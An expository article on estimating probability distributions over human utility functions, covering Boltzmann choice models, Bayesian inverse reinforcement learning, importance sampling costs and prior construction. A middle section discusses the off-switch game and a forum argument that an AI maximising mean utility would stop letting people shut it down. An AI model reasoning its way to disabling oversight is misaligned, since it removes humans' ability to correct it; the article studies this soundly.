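# Sampling and probabilistic programming methods for estimating a distribution over human utility functions

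## What it means to hold a probability distribution over someone's utility function

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person wants more. Nobody can observe a person's utility function directly, and people who try to write down their own will almost certainly get some of it wrong. Some proposals for aligning AI with what people want therefore have a system assign a probability to each of many candidate utility functions and revise the probabilities as it observes what the person does. The revision follows Bayes' theorem, but trying every candidate takes exponentially many evaluations, so practical work relies on approximations. Many of these are sampling methods, which draw a manageable number of candidates to represent the rest. Probabilistic programming is one way to organise the work. A program makes random choices, and a general-purpose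 engine infers from observations which choices probably produced them.

### Utilities, rewards and beliefs

A person whose utility is 1 for tea, 0.4 for water and 0 for coffee prefers tea to water and water to coffee. Under the expected utility hypothesis, these numbers also determine the person's preferences between gambles. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) starts from this hypothesis, which says that people prefer the gamble with the highest average utility. This person should therefore prefer a coin flip between tea and coffee (average 0.5) to a certain glass of water (0.4).

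A reward function is a utility function that scores each step of a process and adds up the scores to get the utility of the whole history. For example, a cleaning robot might earn one point for every dirty tile it wipes. The sum usually includes a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so that a point earned *k* steps from now counts for γ^k. Many sensible utility functions don't have this structure. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention an agent collecting gold coins in a maze with traps, whose utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out and zero if it doesn't. A fixed score per coin can't produce this utility, because each coin adds less than the one before and none of them count if the agent doesn't get out.

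Uncertainty about a utility function differs from uncertainty about the world. A system may know exactly what will happen if it repaints the kitchen yellow but not know whether the owner would like it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalizes uncertainty about utility by treating the utility function as a random variable, $U:\Omega\to(X\to\mathbb{R})$. Each element of Ω determines an entire function from outcomes *X* to real numbers, and the probability distribution is over these functions.

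Three more terms describe how those probabilities change:

- The prior is the probability of each candidate before any evidence, for example one third each for three candidates.
- The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices if a given candidate were the true one. Someone who loves tea orders it often, so a tea order has a high likelihood under "loves tea".
- The posterior is the probability of each candidate after the evidence, for example "loves tea" rising from a third to a half.

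For candidate $U$ and observed choices $D$,

$$P(U\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid U)\,P(U)}{\sum_{U'}P(D\mid U')\,P(U')}.$$

The likelihood needs a choice model, meaning a rule for how a utility function produces behaviour. The simplest rule is that people always take the best option, and it is too strict to use, since a single slip by the person would give the true candidate a probability of zero. The usual replacement is Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility times a rationality coefficient β:

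$$P(o\mid U)=\frac{e^{\beta U(o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\beta U(o')}}.$$

Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 picks tea about 73% of the time. *LESS is More* (2020) traces the formula to mathematical psychology. Luce's choice axiom implies that people pick options with probability proportional to some measure of desirability, and the formula follows if desirability is an exponential function of reward. The paper also describes a known defect, which is that duplicate options distort the predicted probabilities. If someone is indifferent between tea and coffee, adding a second, identical coffee to the menu lowers their predicted chance of picking tea from a half to a third.

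The coefficient β sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. At β = 0 their choices are completely random, and as β goes to infinity they always pick the best option (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann choice as the standard model of human decisions, but argues that a fixed β treats every departure from the person's real preferences as uniform noise, even though some are systematic biases.

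### One update, worked in full

Suppose three candidate utility functions have equal priors: the person likes tea (tea 1, coffee 0), likes coffee (tea 0, coffee 1), or is indifferent (both 0). The rationality coefficient is 1, and the person picks tea twice.

| Candidate | Chance of picking tea once | Likelihood of two teas | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes tea | 0.731 | 0.534 | 0.62 |
| Likes coffee | 0.269 | 0.072 | 0.08 |
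| Indifferent | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.29 |

The first column comes from the Boltzmann formula: *e*/(*e* + 1) for the tea-lover, 1/(*e* + 1) for the coffee-lover, and 1/2 for the person who doesn't care. Squaring each probability gives the likelihood, assuming the two choices are independent given the utility function. The likelihoods add up to 0.857. They need not add up to 1 because they are probabilities of the same event under different hypotheses. The equal priors cancel, so dividing each likelihood by 0.857 gives the posterior.

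After two teas in a row, "likes coffee" has little probability left. "Indifferent" is still close to its initial probability of a third, because someone who flips a coin each time could easily choose tea twice. That person would be very unlikely to choose tea ten times in a row, so ten teas would raise the probability of "likes tea" to about 0.98.

The posterior also depends heavily on β, even when the evidence and the candidate utility functions stay the same. With β = 5, the same two cups of tea put "likes tea" at 0.80 and "indifferent" at 0.20, with almost nothing left for coffee. With β = 0, the posterior equals the prior, since the choices of a person who acts at random carry no information about their tastes. Choices can't distinguish some utility functions at any value of β. A person with tea at 11 and coffee at 10 behaves exactly like one with tea at 1 and coffee at 0, because Boltzmann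 choice depends only on differences in utility.

### When choices come in sequence

Most behaviour of interest unfolds over time, and a single action only makes sense given what it leads to. The standard description is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, rewards and a discount rate. For example, suppose a person is standing in the hall in a row of four places (kitchen, hall, street and café). They can step left or right. The kitchen has tea, the café has coffee, and the episode ends when they reach either place.

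Here the optimal Q-value takes the place of an option's utility. It is the expected discounted reward of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and reaching the preferred drink gives a reward of 1. For the tea-lover, stepping left from the hall has a Q-value of 0.9. Stepping right has a Q-value of 0.729, because the tea-lover can still turn round and reach the kitchen two steps later. For the coffee-lover, stepping left has a Q-value of 0 and stepping right has a Q-value of 0.81.

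Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these Q-values to make the likelihood of an action in a state proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. They assume that the person follows a fixed policy, a rule for acting that does not change over time, so the likelihood of a whole record of behaviour is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. With β = 1, one observed step to the left has likelihoods of about 0.54, 0.31 and 0.50 under the three candidates, and equal priors become 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37. A step towards the kitchen is much weaker evidence of liking tea than an order of tea, because a tea-lover loses so little by going the wrong way.

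The calculation also required working out the best course of action under every candidate utility function before scoring a single step. This is quick in a corridor of four places, but in a large environment it is a serious planning problem, and each new candidate adds another.

### Why the best guess is not enough

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to keep the whole posterior, although keeping only the most probable candidate would be simpler. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited observations, and in practice observations are limited.

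Ramachandran and Amir illustrate the first of these with a four-state example. The person keeps returning to one state, where their chosen action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. They might value that state, or they might value one of the other two and return only because it leads there. The behaviour fits all three explanations, so outputting only one of them is arbitrary. Ramachandran and Amir add that the posterior in such problems typically has several peaks, so the mean represents it better than the highest peak does.

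An agent that keeps only its best guess about someone's utility function, and discards the rest of the distribution, can choose worse actions. Suppose a household agent could clear out the garage. With probability 0.6, the owner wants the space and clearing it has a utility of +100. With probability 0.4, the boxes hold things the owner treasures and clearing it has a utility of −100. Leaving the garage alone has a utility of 0. Clearing it at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If the agent can ask first without losing any utility, it clears the garage only if the owner wants the space, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. An agent that kept only its best guess would assign clearing the garage a utility of +100, have no reason to ask, and do serious damage with probability 0.4.

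The gap of 40 is the value of information, which is the expected utility of deciding after the answer minus the expected utility of deciding now. *Value of Information* (2026) takes this notion from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 decision theory. The agent should ask whenever the value of information exceeds the utility lost by bothering the person, so here it should ask if that loss is below 40. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that, before subtracting this loss, asking is never worth less than acting immediately, provided the agent maximises over enough samples when it acts. Intuitively, the agent can ignore a useless answer.

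*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human veto it. If the human vetoes exactly the plans that are bad for her, the robot's gain from announcing its plan is the smaller of the probability-weighted benefit in the good cases and the probability-weighted harm in the bad ones. For the garage these are 60 and 40, so the gain is again 40.

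A veto differs from an answer only in that the robot cannot ignore it. Suppose the owner judges the garage plan correctly with probability *q*. Leaving the decision to her is then worth 100*q* − 40, which exceeds the 20 from going ahead only if *q* is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. They also prove that a robot certain of the human's utility function will defer only to a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes, in a different formal setting, that when the human is only boundedly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utilities.

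Resolving uncertainty about someone's utility function is useful only if the answer could change the agent's decision. If clearing the garage were worth either +100 or +10, with the same probabilities, the agent would clear it without asking. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that a good decision usually requires far less than full knowledge of someone's preferences. Errors in approximating the posterior are therefore harmless in the parts that no decision depends on.

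### When the uncertainty stops mattering

An agent can be unsure of someone's utility function and still act without caution. Suppose the owner of the garage is unreachable and the agent expects to learn nothing more. If clearing the garage has an expected value of 20 and doing nothing has a value of 0, the agent clears the garage, just as it would if it were certain that clearing was worth 20.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, given a distribution over reward functions in an MDP, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. This follows from linearity. For any fixed policy, the value of a state is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment. The policy's average value over all candidate reward functions therefore equals its value under the mean reward function, so the same policy maximises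 both. This simplifies computation, because the agent can plan once for the mean instead of planning for thousands of candidates. It is a drawback for safety, because the agent behaves as if it were certain of the mean reward function, however uncertain the distribution is.

The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected value and cannot learn more. If either condition is dropped, uncertainty about the utility function matters again. For example, an agent that judged the garage plan by the worst 40% of its probability distribution would value the plan at −100 and leave the boxes alone. Bajgar and colleagues use their posterior to derive risk-averse policies of this general kind.

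The other condition is that the agent expects to learn. The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* argues that the intuition about cautious agents is really about this expected learning. It measures expected learning as the expected KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of the agent's future beliefs from its present ones. The garage agent expects to gain 0.97 bits when the owner is on the phone and none when the owner is unreachable, though it is equally uncertain in both cases.

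A commenter on the post accepts the point but disputes its importance. In the commenter's view, maximising the average would be fine if the prior gave the true utility function a reasonable probability and the choice model interpreted behaviour correctly, even though the resulting system would no longer let people shut it down. The commenter doubts that anyone can guarantee either condition. That seems the right thing to worry about, and neither condition depends on how well the sampling works.

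### Where the task comes from

Engineers studied an early version of the problem as inverse optimal control, which Bajgar and colleagues date to Kalman in 1964. The machine-learning version begins with Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In his formulation, as quoted by Ramachandran and Amir, the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and learns behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and gives three algorithms for extracting one.

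The idea of keeping a distribution over utility functions came from two fields. In decision analysis, Chajewska, Koller and Parr assumed a distribution over a user's utility functions and refined it by asking questions. In machine learning, Ramachandran and Amir gave the first Bayesian treatment of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), putting a prior over reward functions and sampling from the posterior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later connected the two approaches by restating IRL as preference elicitation, with priors on both the rewards and the rationality coefficient.

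Much of this work aims only to get a machine to do a task about as well as the person demonstrating it. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger goal of learning a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a system maximising it could serve people better than they could serve themselves. Copying people isn't enough for this, because the system has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. The post treats the idea as a way to define good behaviour and sets aside how to compute it. It assumes unlimited computing power and allows data such as a person's reactions in any simulated environment, with false memories of how they got there. Commenters on the post question whether a true utility function exists.

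More recent proposals would look for the utility function inside an AI system. In *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which draws on Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal, an AI first learns a predictive model of the world, including the person it serves. One component extracts a probability distribution over the person's policy, and a second converts it into a distribution over their utility function, favouring simple functions and functions that the policy serves well. The evidence then includes everything the model has learned about what the person would do in situations that never arose. The prior covers every utility function that a computer program can express, instead of three candidates in a table.

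## What trying every candidate costs

With three candidate utility functions, applying Bayes' theorem takes three likelihoods and a division. Suppose someone looking for a flat cares about 20 features, such as rent, daylight and distance to work. Each candidate is then a list of 20 weights, and a flat's utility is the weighted sum of its features. If each weight has 10 possible levels, there are 10^20 candidates. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years to score them all.

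Rainforth (2017), in *Automating Inference, Learning, and Design using Probabilistic Programming*, gives the general rule that *D* quantities with *K* possible values each have $K^D$ combinations. A 21st feature would raise the 3,200 years to 32,000. Richer classes of candidates take even longer to search. For example, there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, programs of 100 bits, which is roughly the space that a 12-letter word takes up. Trying them all at the same speed would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe, even if every program finished instantly, and some never finish.

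Enumeration takes far less work if the weights are independent under the prior and every choice was between two flats that differed in a single feature. Each choice is then evidence about only one weight, so 20 separate tables with 10 rows each give the same posterior as the table with 10^20 rows. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (2012) saves work in a related way, by solving a subproblem once when many possible runs of a program share it. But real flats differ in many features at once, so a single choice is evidence about several weights jointly. A person who takes a bright, expensive flat may care a lot about daylight or very little about money, and a table for daylight alone can't record that. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) notes that exact methods in general place heavy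 restrictions on the programs they accept.

### Drawing candidates until one fits

The simplest sampling method is rejection sampling. Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012) use it in *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* to define what it means to condition a probabilistic program on an observation. Their procedure, QUERY, runs the program, checks whether the result meets a condition, and starts again if it doesn't. In one of their examples, the program picks a whole number from 1 to 180, and the number must be divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Only the six multiples of 30 pass, so QUERY needs 30 runs on average.

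For utility functions, the program draws a candidate from the prior, simulates the person's choices under it, and keeps it only if every simulated choice matches the real one. The surviving candidates are exact samples from the posterior. Each survivor takes 1/P(D) draws on average, where P(D), the denominator in Bayes' theorem, is the probability of the observed choices under the prior and the choice model. For the person who picked tea twice, P(D) is 0.857/3, or 0.286, so rejection sampling needs an average of 3.5 draws per survivor.

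The number of draws needed rises quickly with more data. Suppose the flat-hunter has made 50 choices between two flats, and the prior predicted them no better than a coin flip. Then P(D) is 2^−50, and each survivor takes about 10^15 draws, or 13 days at a billion draws a second. A prior that gave each choice a probability of 0.8, given the choices before it, would reduce this to about 70,000 draws, but the number would still grow exponentially with the number of choices.

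One could skip the simulation and keep each candidate with a probability equal to its likelihood. *Variational Program Inference* (2010) describes this version and finds it also too slow, because the evidence is highly improbable in most interesting problems. Freer and colleagues use QUERY to specify the right answer, which other algorithms can then reach faster, and don't intend anyone to run it as written.

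Much of the waste in rejection sampling comes from having to reproduce the randomness in the person's choices. If the person chose completely at random (β = 0), the posterior would equal the prior, so a single draw from the prior would be an exact posterior sample. Rejection sampling would still need about 10^15 draws on average, because it accepts a draw only when all 50 simulated choices match the person's.

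### Weighting the draws

Importance sampling draws candidates from a proposal distribution, keeps every draw, and weights each one by its posterior probability divided by its proposal probability. If the proposal is the prior, the weight is proportional to the likelihood, so noise that affects all candidates equally cancels out. A weighted average over the draws then estimates the average over the posterior. The method works poorly when almost all the draws fit the data badly, because the one or two that happen to fit better carry nearly all the weight.

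Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws are enough. The answer depends on the KL divergence of the posterior from the proposal,

$$L=\sum_U P(U\mid D)\,\ln\frac{P(U\mid D)}{q(U)},$$

where *q* is the proposal. The required sample size is about $e^{L}$. At 3 nats this is about 20 draws, and at 20 nats it is about 5 × 10^8.

The result requires that the proposal give some probability to every candidate that the posterior does, that the quantity to average have a finite mean square under the posterior, and that the logarithm of the weight stay close to its mean, *L*, for typical posterior candidates. If the logarithm typically varies by *s*, the theorem fixes the sample size only up to a factor of $e^{O(s)}$. With *L* = 20 and *s* = 4, the estimate of about 5 × 10^8 samples already covers a range from 10^7 to 3 × 10^10.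 The theorem's lower limit on sample size is for the worst case, so some averages may be accurate with fewer samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's guarantee improves slowly as the number of draws rises above the threshold. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) applies their theorem to rare events and derives an error bound that shrinks as the fourth root of the sample size, so making the bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis say their bounds may not be tight, so the actual error may fall faster.

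Below the threshold, the method can give a confident but wrong answer. With 160,000 draws (about $e^{12}$) on a problem at 20 nats, the theorem gives at least a 98% chance that every draw has a log-weight of 16 or less. If the posterior clusters around a log-weight of 20, the sampled candidates together have little posterior probability. The weighted sample still assigns them a total probability of 1 because it contains no other candidates, so an agent using it would be sure of something false about what the person wants.

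The usual check doesn't reliably catch this. It estimates the variance of the answer from the draws, so if they all missed the important region, the estimate can't reflect it. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which the proposal tosses 100 fair coins and the target's coins land heads 70% of the time. Up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and was a poor guide to the actual error. They suggest instead accepting the sample once the largest weight's expected share of the total falls below a threshold such as 0.01. They also construct a case where their test fails, in which one candidate out of a very large number holds half the probability.

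Even the exact variance is a poor guide to the sample size. For the coins, the KL divergence of 8.2 nats implies about 3,700 draws, while the variance implies 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* attributes such gaps to rare, very large weights, which dominate a variance but affect an average of logarithms much less. The variance can be infinite when the KL divergence is finite.

### Why the divergence grows

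The number of candidates matters less than how far the data move the posterior from the proposal. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of paths across a square grid that only go up or right. A 100 × 100 grid has about 9 × 10^58 such paths. Under their proposal, a coin toss decides each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. This distribution is so close to uniform over the paths that $e^{L}$ is only about 4.

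For utility functions with many weights, the prior is rarely that close to the posterior. Suppose each weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, and the data shrink this to *s* for each weight independently. The divergence then averages ln(1/*s*) per weight. Shrinking the standard deviation tenfold adds 2.3 nats for one weight and 46 nats for 20 weights, which requires 10^20 draws. That is the size of the original table, because narrowing a weight tenfold is much like picking one level out of ten.

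More data also increase the required sample size. In this kind of model, quadrupling the number of equally informative choices halves the standard deviation of every weight. With 20 weights, this multiplies the required sample by 2^20, or about a million.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses how less noise in the observations, a wider prior and more dimensions move the posterior further from the proposal. In a choice model, a higher rationality coefficient β has the same effect as less noise. After two observed choices of tea, the posterior is 0.24 nats from the prior when β is 1, and 0.59 nats when β is 5. Choices therefore reveal more about a person's utility function when the person chooses reliably, but the prior becomes a worse proposal for sampling it.

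The growth is only a tendency, and a single choice can reverse it. For example, observing one choice of tea moves the posterior 0.07 nats from the prior, and observing a choice of coffee right afterwards brings it back to within 0.007 nats.

A better proposal reduces the divergence directly, and some methods learn one from experience. Tempering instead moves from the prior to the posterior through intermediate distributions. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) treats it as the alternative to drawing more samples. If ten successive distributions each lay 2 nats from the one before, each step would need on the order of 7 draws, compared with 5 × 10^8 for a single jump of 20 nats. The saving depends on being able to produce fresh samples at every step, which takes work that a single jump doesn't require.

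### Search, evaluation and averaging

A sampling method does three kinds of computation: search finds the candidates with high posterior probability, evaluation scores a single candidate, and averaging turns posterior samples into an answer, such as the expected utility of an action. The enormous numbers so far all come from search.

Rainforth illustrates the difficulty of search with a ball inside the smallest box that holds it. A random point in the box lands in the ball about once in 400 tries in 10 dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the probability is 1.9 × 10^−70. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids such blind draws by taking small steps from candidates that already fit well, but it may take a very long time to move from one group of good candidates to another.

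Evaluation takes little computation in the flat-hunter's case. Scoring 20 weights on 50 choices between two flats takes 50 × 2 × 20 = 2,000 multiplications, plus a few exponentials. In an MDP, scoring a candidate requires its optimal Q-values, which usually come from a method such as value iteration. Value iteration sweeps through the states repeatedly, updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

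With 1,000 states and 4 actions, one sweep takes up to 4 million multiplications. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by the discount rate. At a rate of 0.9, cutting that error to a thousandth of its starting value takes 66 sweeps, or about 260 million multiplications per candidate. At a billion multiplications a second, a million candidates take 2 seconds for the flats and 3 days for the MDP.

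The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of things that can vary. For example, 20 light switches have about a million possible settings. A better sampler evaluates fewer candidates, but each evaluation takes as much computation as before unless the method also plans more efficiently or reuses work between candidates.

Averaging is the easy part. Suppose someone has *N* independent posterior samples and wants the mean of some quantity *f*, whose standard deviation under the posterior is σ. The errors of the individual samples are independent, so they partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is

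$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The number of weights isn't in the formula, so it can matter only through σ, which has a fixed upper limit for many questions. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person prefers this flat to that one, σ is at most 0.5. A hundred samples therefore give the probability of a yes to within about 0.05, and 10,000 give it to within about 0.005, whether the utility function has 3 weights or 3 million. For the garage from the previous section, worth either +100 or −100, σ is 98. With a hundred samples, its expected utility of 20 is about two standard errors above zero, which is usually enough to get the decision right.

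Rainforth points out that this square-root rate is slow for numerical integration. In one dimension, Simpson's rule, which samples a smooth curve at regular points, has an error that falls as the fourth power of the number of points. But such rules quickly lose their advantage as dimensions are added. The square-root formula also holds exactly only when the samples are independent. Neighbouring samples in a Markov chain resemble each other, so a thousand of them give a less accurate estimate than a thousand independent ones.

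Sampling can mislead the agent when rare candidates have extreme stakes. Suppose that clearing the garage has a utility of 20 under almost every candidate, but a utility of −1,000,000 under a group of candidates with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The expected utility is about −80, so the agent should leave the garage alone. But even if the agent correctly draws a thousand independent samples from the posterior, about 90% of the time they will include no candidate from the rare group. The agent will then calculate an expected utility of exactly 20 and clear the garage.

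Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for estimating the probability of a rare event to within a small percentage. The required sample size depends on the KL divergence of the target, restricted to the event, from the proposal. For draws directly from the posterior, the sample size is one over the probability of the event, or 10,000 draws for the garage. If a proposal drew half its candidates from the dangerous group in the right proportions, the divergence would be only ln 2.

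For a known quantity *f*, the best proposal, given by Rainforth, draws each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability times the absolute value of *f*. Abbasnejad (2017), in *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning*, derives proposals for choosing the right action. In a simulated power plant with 100 dimensions, samples from the true distribution failed to identify the best action, while samples from the new proposal identified it some of the time. The uncertain quantity was the state of the plant, but the thesis also extends the method to uncertain utilities. Reichelt (2024), in *Automating Bayesian Computation for Stochastic Simulators with Probabilistic Programming*, lets the user of a probabilistic program specify the average they want, so that the system can tailor its sampling to it. These methods help only if they can find the high-stakes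 candidates, and that search uses some of the computation they save.

### Why there is no general shortcut

Results on Bayesian networks make it very unlikely that any algorithm can find the posterior quickly for every prior and every choice model. A Bayesian network is a set of random variables with arrows between them and, for each variable, a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains the main results. Cooper showed in 1990 that computing exact conditional probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

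Dagum and Luby extended this to approximations in 1993, showing that it is NP-hard to get within either a fixed margin or a fixed factor of the right probability. The margin has to be below a half, since an algorithm could otherwise output 0.5 every time. Randomness doesn't help, because a fast randomised algorithm that succeeded with high probability would imply that randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly, which complexity theorists do not believe.

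The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. It could contain 100 yes-or-no facts about what the flat-hunter wants, each with a prior probability of a half, and a long list of strict conditions such as "wants a garden, or doesn't mind noise, or works from home". The probability that all the conditions hold is above zero only if some combination of answers satisfies every one of them. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Approximating the probability to within a fixed factor would also answer that question, because the approximation would be zero exactly when the probability is zero. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) shows that it is NP-hard even to tell whether a simple simulation needs a finite number of samples.

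These results are about the worst case, which requires some probabilities to be close to 0 or 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An optimal approximation algorithm for Bayesian-inference*, note that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins describes their randomised algorithm, which runs in polynomial time as long as no variable's probabilities change too much with the values of the variables that point to it. Boltzmann choice has this property for a single decision. If two options have utilities between 0 and 1, the probability of picking one of them varies by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$ across all candidates, which is 2.7 when β is 1. For a perfectly rational chooser, this factor has no limit. But these factors multiply across choices, so after 50 choices the likelihoods of two candidates can differ by a factor of $e^{50}$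 even at β = 1. Sampling from the prior can therefore take a lot of computation even when each choice is noisy.

Inference can be harder for programs in general than for networks. *On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) shows that a computer can sample from some distributions whose conditional distributions no computer can calculate at all. So no inference engine can handle every probabilistic program.

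Efficient methods have to exploit some structure particular to the problem. Rainforth observes that the posterior often has nearly all its probability in a small part of the space, and that algorithms differ mainly in what they assume about that part. Probabilistic programs can make some of this structure explicit. For example, Reichelt treats a program with random branches as a mixture of its possible paths and fits each path separately. The table lists the structure each family of methods relies on and what happens when a problem lacks it.

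| Family of methods | Structure it exploits | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration and dynamic programming | Weights that separate into small groups, or subproblems that repeat | The table grows exponentially |
| Rejection sampling | Data that the prior predicts well | Almost every draw fails |
| Importance sampling | A proposal close to the posterior | A few draws carry all the weight |
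| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Good candidates that small steps can connect | The walk stays around one peak |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Intermediate distributions that each lie close to the last | Most of the population dies out at a single step |
| Variational inference | A posterior that a convenient family can imitate, often one with nearly independent parts | The fit misses peaks or links between weights |
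| Path-by-path inference in probabilistic programs | A manageable number of branches that matter | The search for good branches becomes exponential |

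## Choosing the candidates and the prior

Before sampling starts, someone has to decide which utility functions are candidates and how probable each one is. This decision sets the size of the search and limits what the system can learn, because a utility function with a prior probability of zero stays at zero after any amount of evidence.

A candidate utility function only has to cover the decisions it will inform. *Intertheoretic utility comparison outcomes strategies and utilities* describes an agent with two actions, one leading to a known world and the other to a complicated gamble over many worlds. There are vast numbers of utility functions over those worlds, but if the agent never acts again, only the utility of the known world and the expected utility of the gamble matter. An assistant that keeps meeting new decisions can't use this shortcut, because its candidates have to score options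 nobody has listed yet. This usually means describing outcomes by their attributes.

### Weights and interactions

Suppose we describe a flat by ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it has a balcony or a lift. There are 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of flat, so a utility function that assigns each kind its own unrelated value needs 1,024 numbers. If the utility is additive, meaning that each attribute contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, it needs only 10 weights. Adding a term for each of the 45 pairs of attributes brings the total to 55. If each number can take ten possible levels, there are 10^1024 candidate utility functions with a separate value for each kind of flat, 10^55 with weights and pair terms, and 10^10 with weights alone.

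Additive functions can't represent cases where one attribute changes the value of another. Someone may like milk in tea and lemon in tea but hate them together, because the milk curdles. If plain tea has a utility of 0 and milk and lemon each add 1, an additive function gives tea with both a utility of 2. A pairwise term of −3 corrects this to −1. Without that term, every order of tea with milk or tea with lemon makes the system more confident that the person wants both together.

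Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, use a factored utility function, which is a sum of subutility functions that each depend on a small group of attributes. The groups can overlap. For four attributes A, B, C and D with three values each, the groups {A}, {B, C} and {C, D} need 17 numbers, including an overall constant, instead of one for each of the 81 possible outcomes. The count grows at most linearly with the number of groups but exponentially with the size of each group.

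Asking people which groups of attributes they use doesn't work well, because the utility of one attribute on its own has no intuitive meaning. It depends on what the person assumes about the other attributes. Chajewska and Koller therefore learned the groups from data.

### Learning a prior from other people

Chajewska and Koller's data came from interviews with women deciding whether to have prenatal tests. Five attributes described each outcome: the test, whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she could have a later pregnancy. These combine into 108 outcomes, and interviewers covered about 10 an hour. Chajewska and Koller used the answers of the 51 women, out of 70, who completed an interview about 22 of the outcomes.

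In the model, each woman belongs to one of a few types. Within a type, the coefficients of the subutility functions follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, so the prior for a new woman is a mixture of Gaussians. Each type can have its own grouping of attributes. To find the groupings, the algorithm tries small changes, such as adding an attribute to a group or starting a new group. After each change, it refits the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each woman's type and coefficients, and re-estimating the distributions. It then scores the grouping by the approximate probability of the data and keeps the best change. It uses random restarts to escape local optima.

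The best models had three types with different groupings. They also linked the utility of losing the pregnancy to Down's syndrome and to the chance of a later pregnancy, which makes intuitive sense. But the three types are at best a hint, because the database covers only 51 women. Chajewska and Koller warn that it is too small to reveal the true structure, and their simulations support this. With two types and only three attributes, samples of 10 to 100 simulated people always produced one fully additive type and one type with every interaction, whatever the true structure was. It took 1,000 to 5,000 people to get within one attribute of the right structure.

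Knowing the structure would shorten the next person's interview to one question per model parameter. If utility were fully additive over the five attributes, that would be 9 questions instead of 108.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used the same data to measure how many questions a prior saves. Their system asks whether a woman would prefer a given outcome for certain or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. It picks the question with the highest value of information and stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold. For women whose answers were not used to build the prior, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose threshold, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one. It never needed more than 16. Measuring just one utility precisely takes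 a series of these yes-or-no questions.

On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 with the loose threshold and 0.001 to 0.015 with the strict one. The largest individual losses were 0.28 and 0.087, respectively, so the loose threshold could produce distinctly bad advice. The database was too small to fit a mixture of types reliably, so Chajewska and colleagues used a Gaussian with no correlations between outcomes. Under that model, an answer about one outcome gives no information about the others, so the saving must have come from the population averages and from skipping questions that couldn't change the recommendation.

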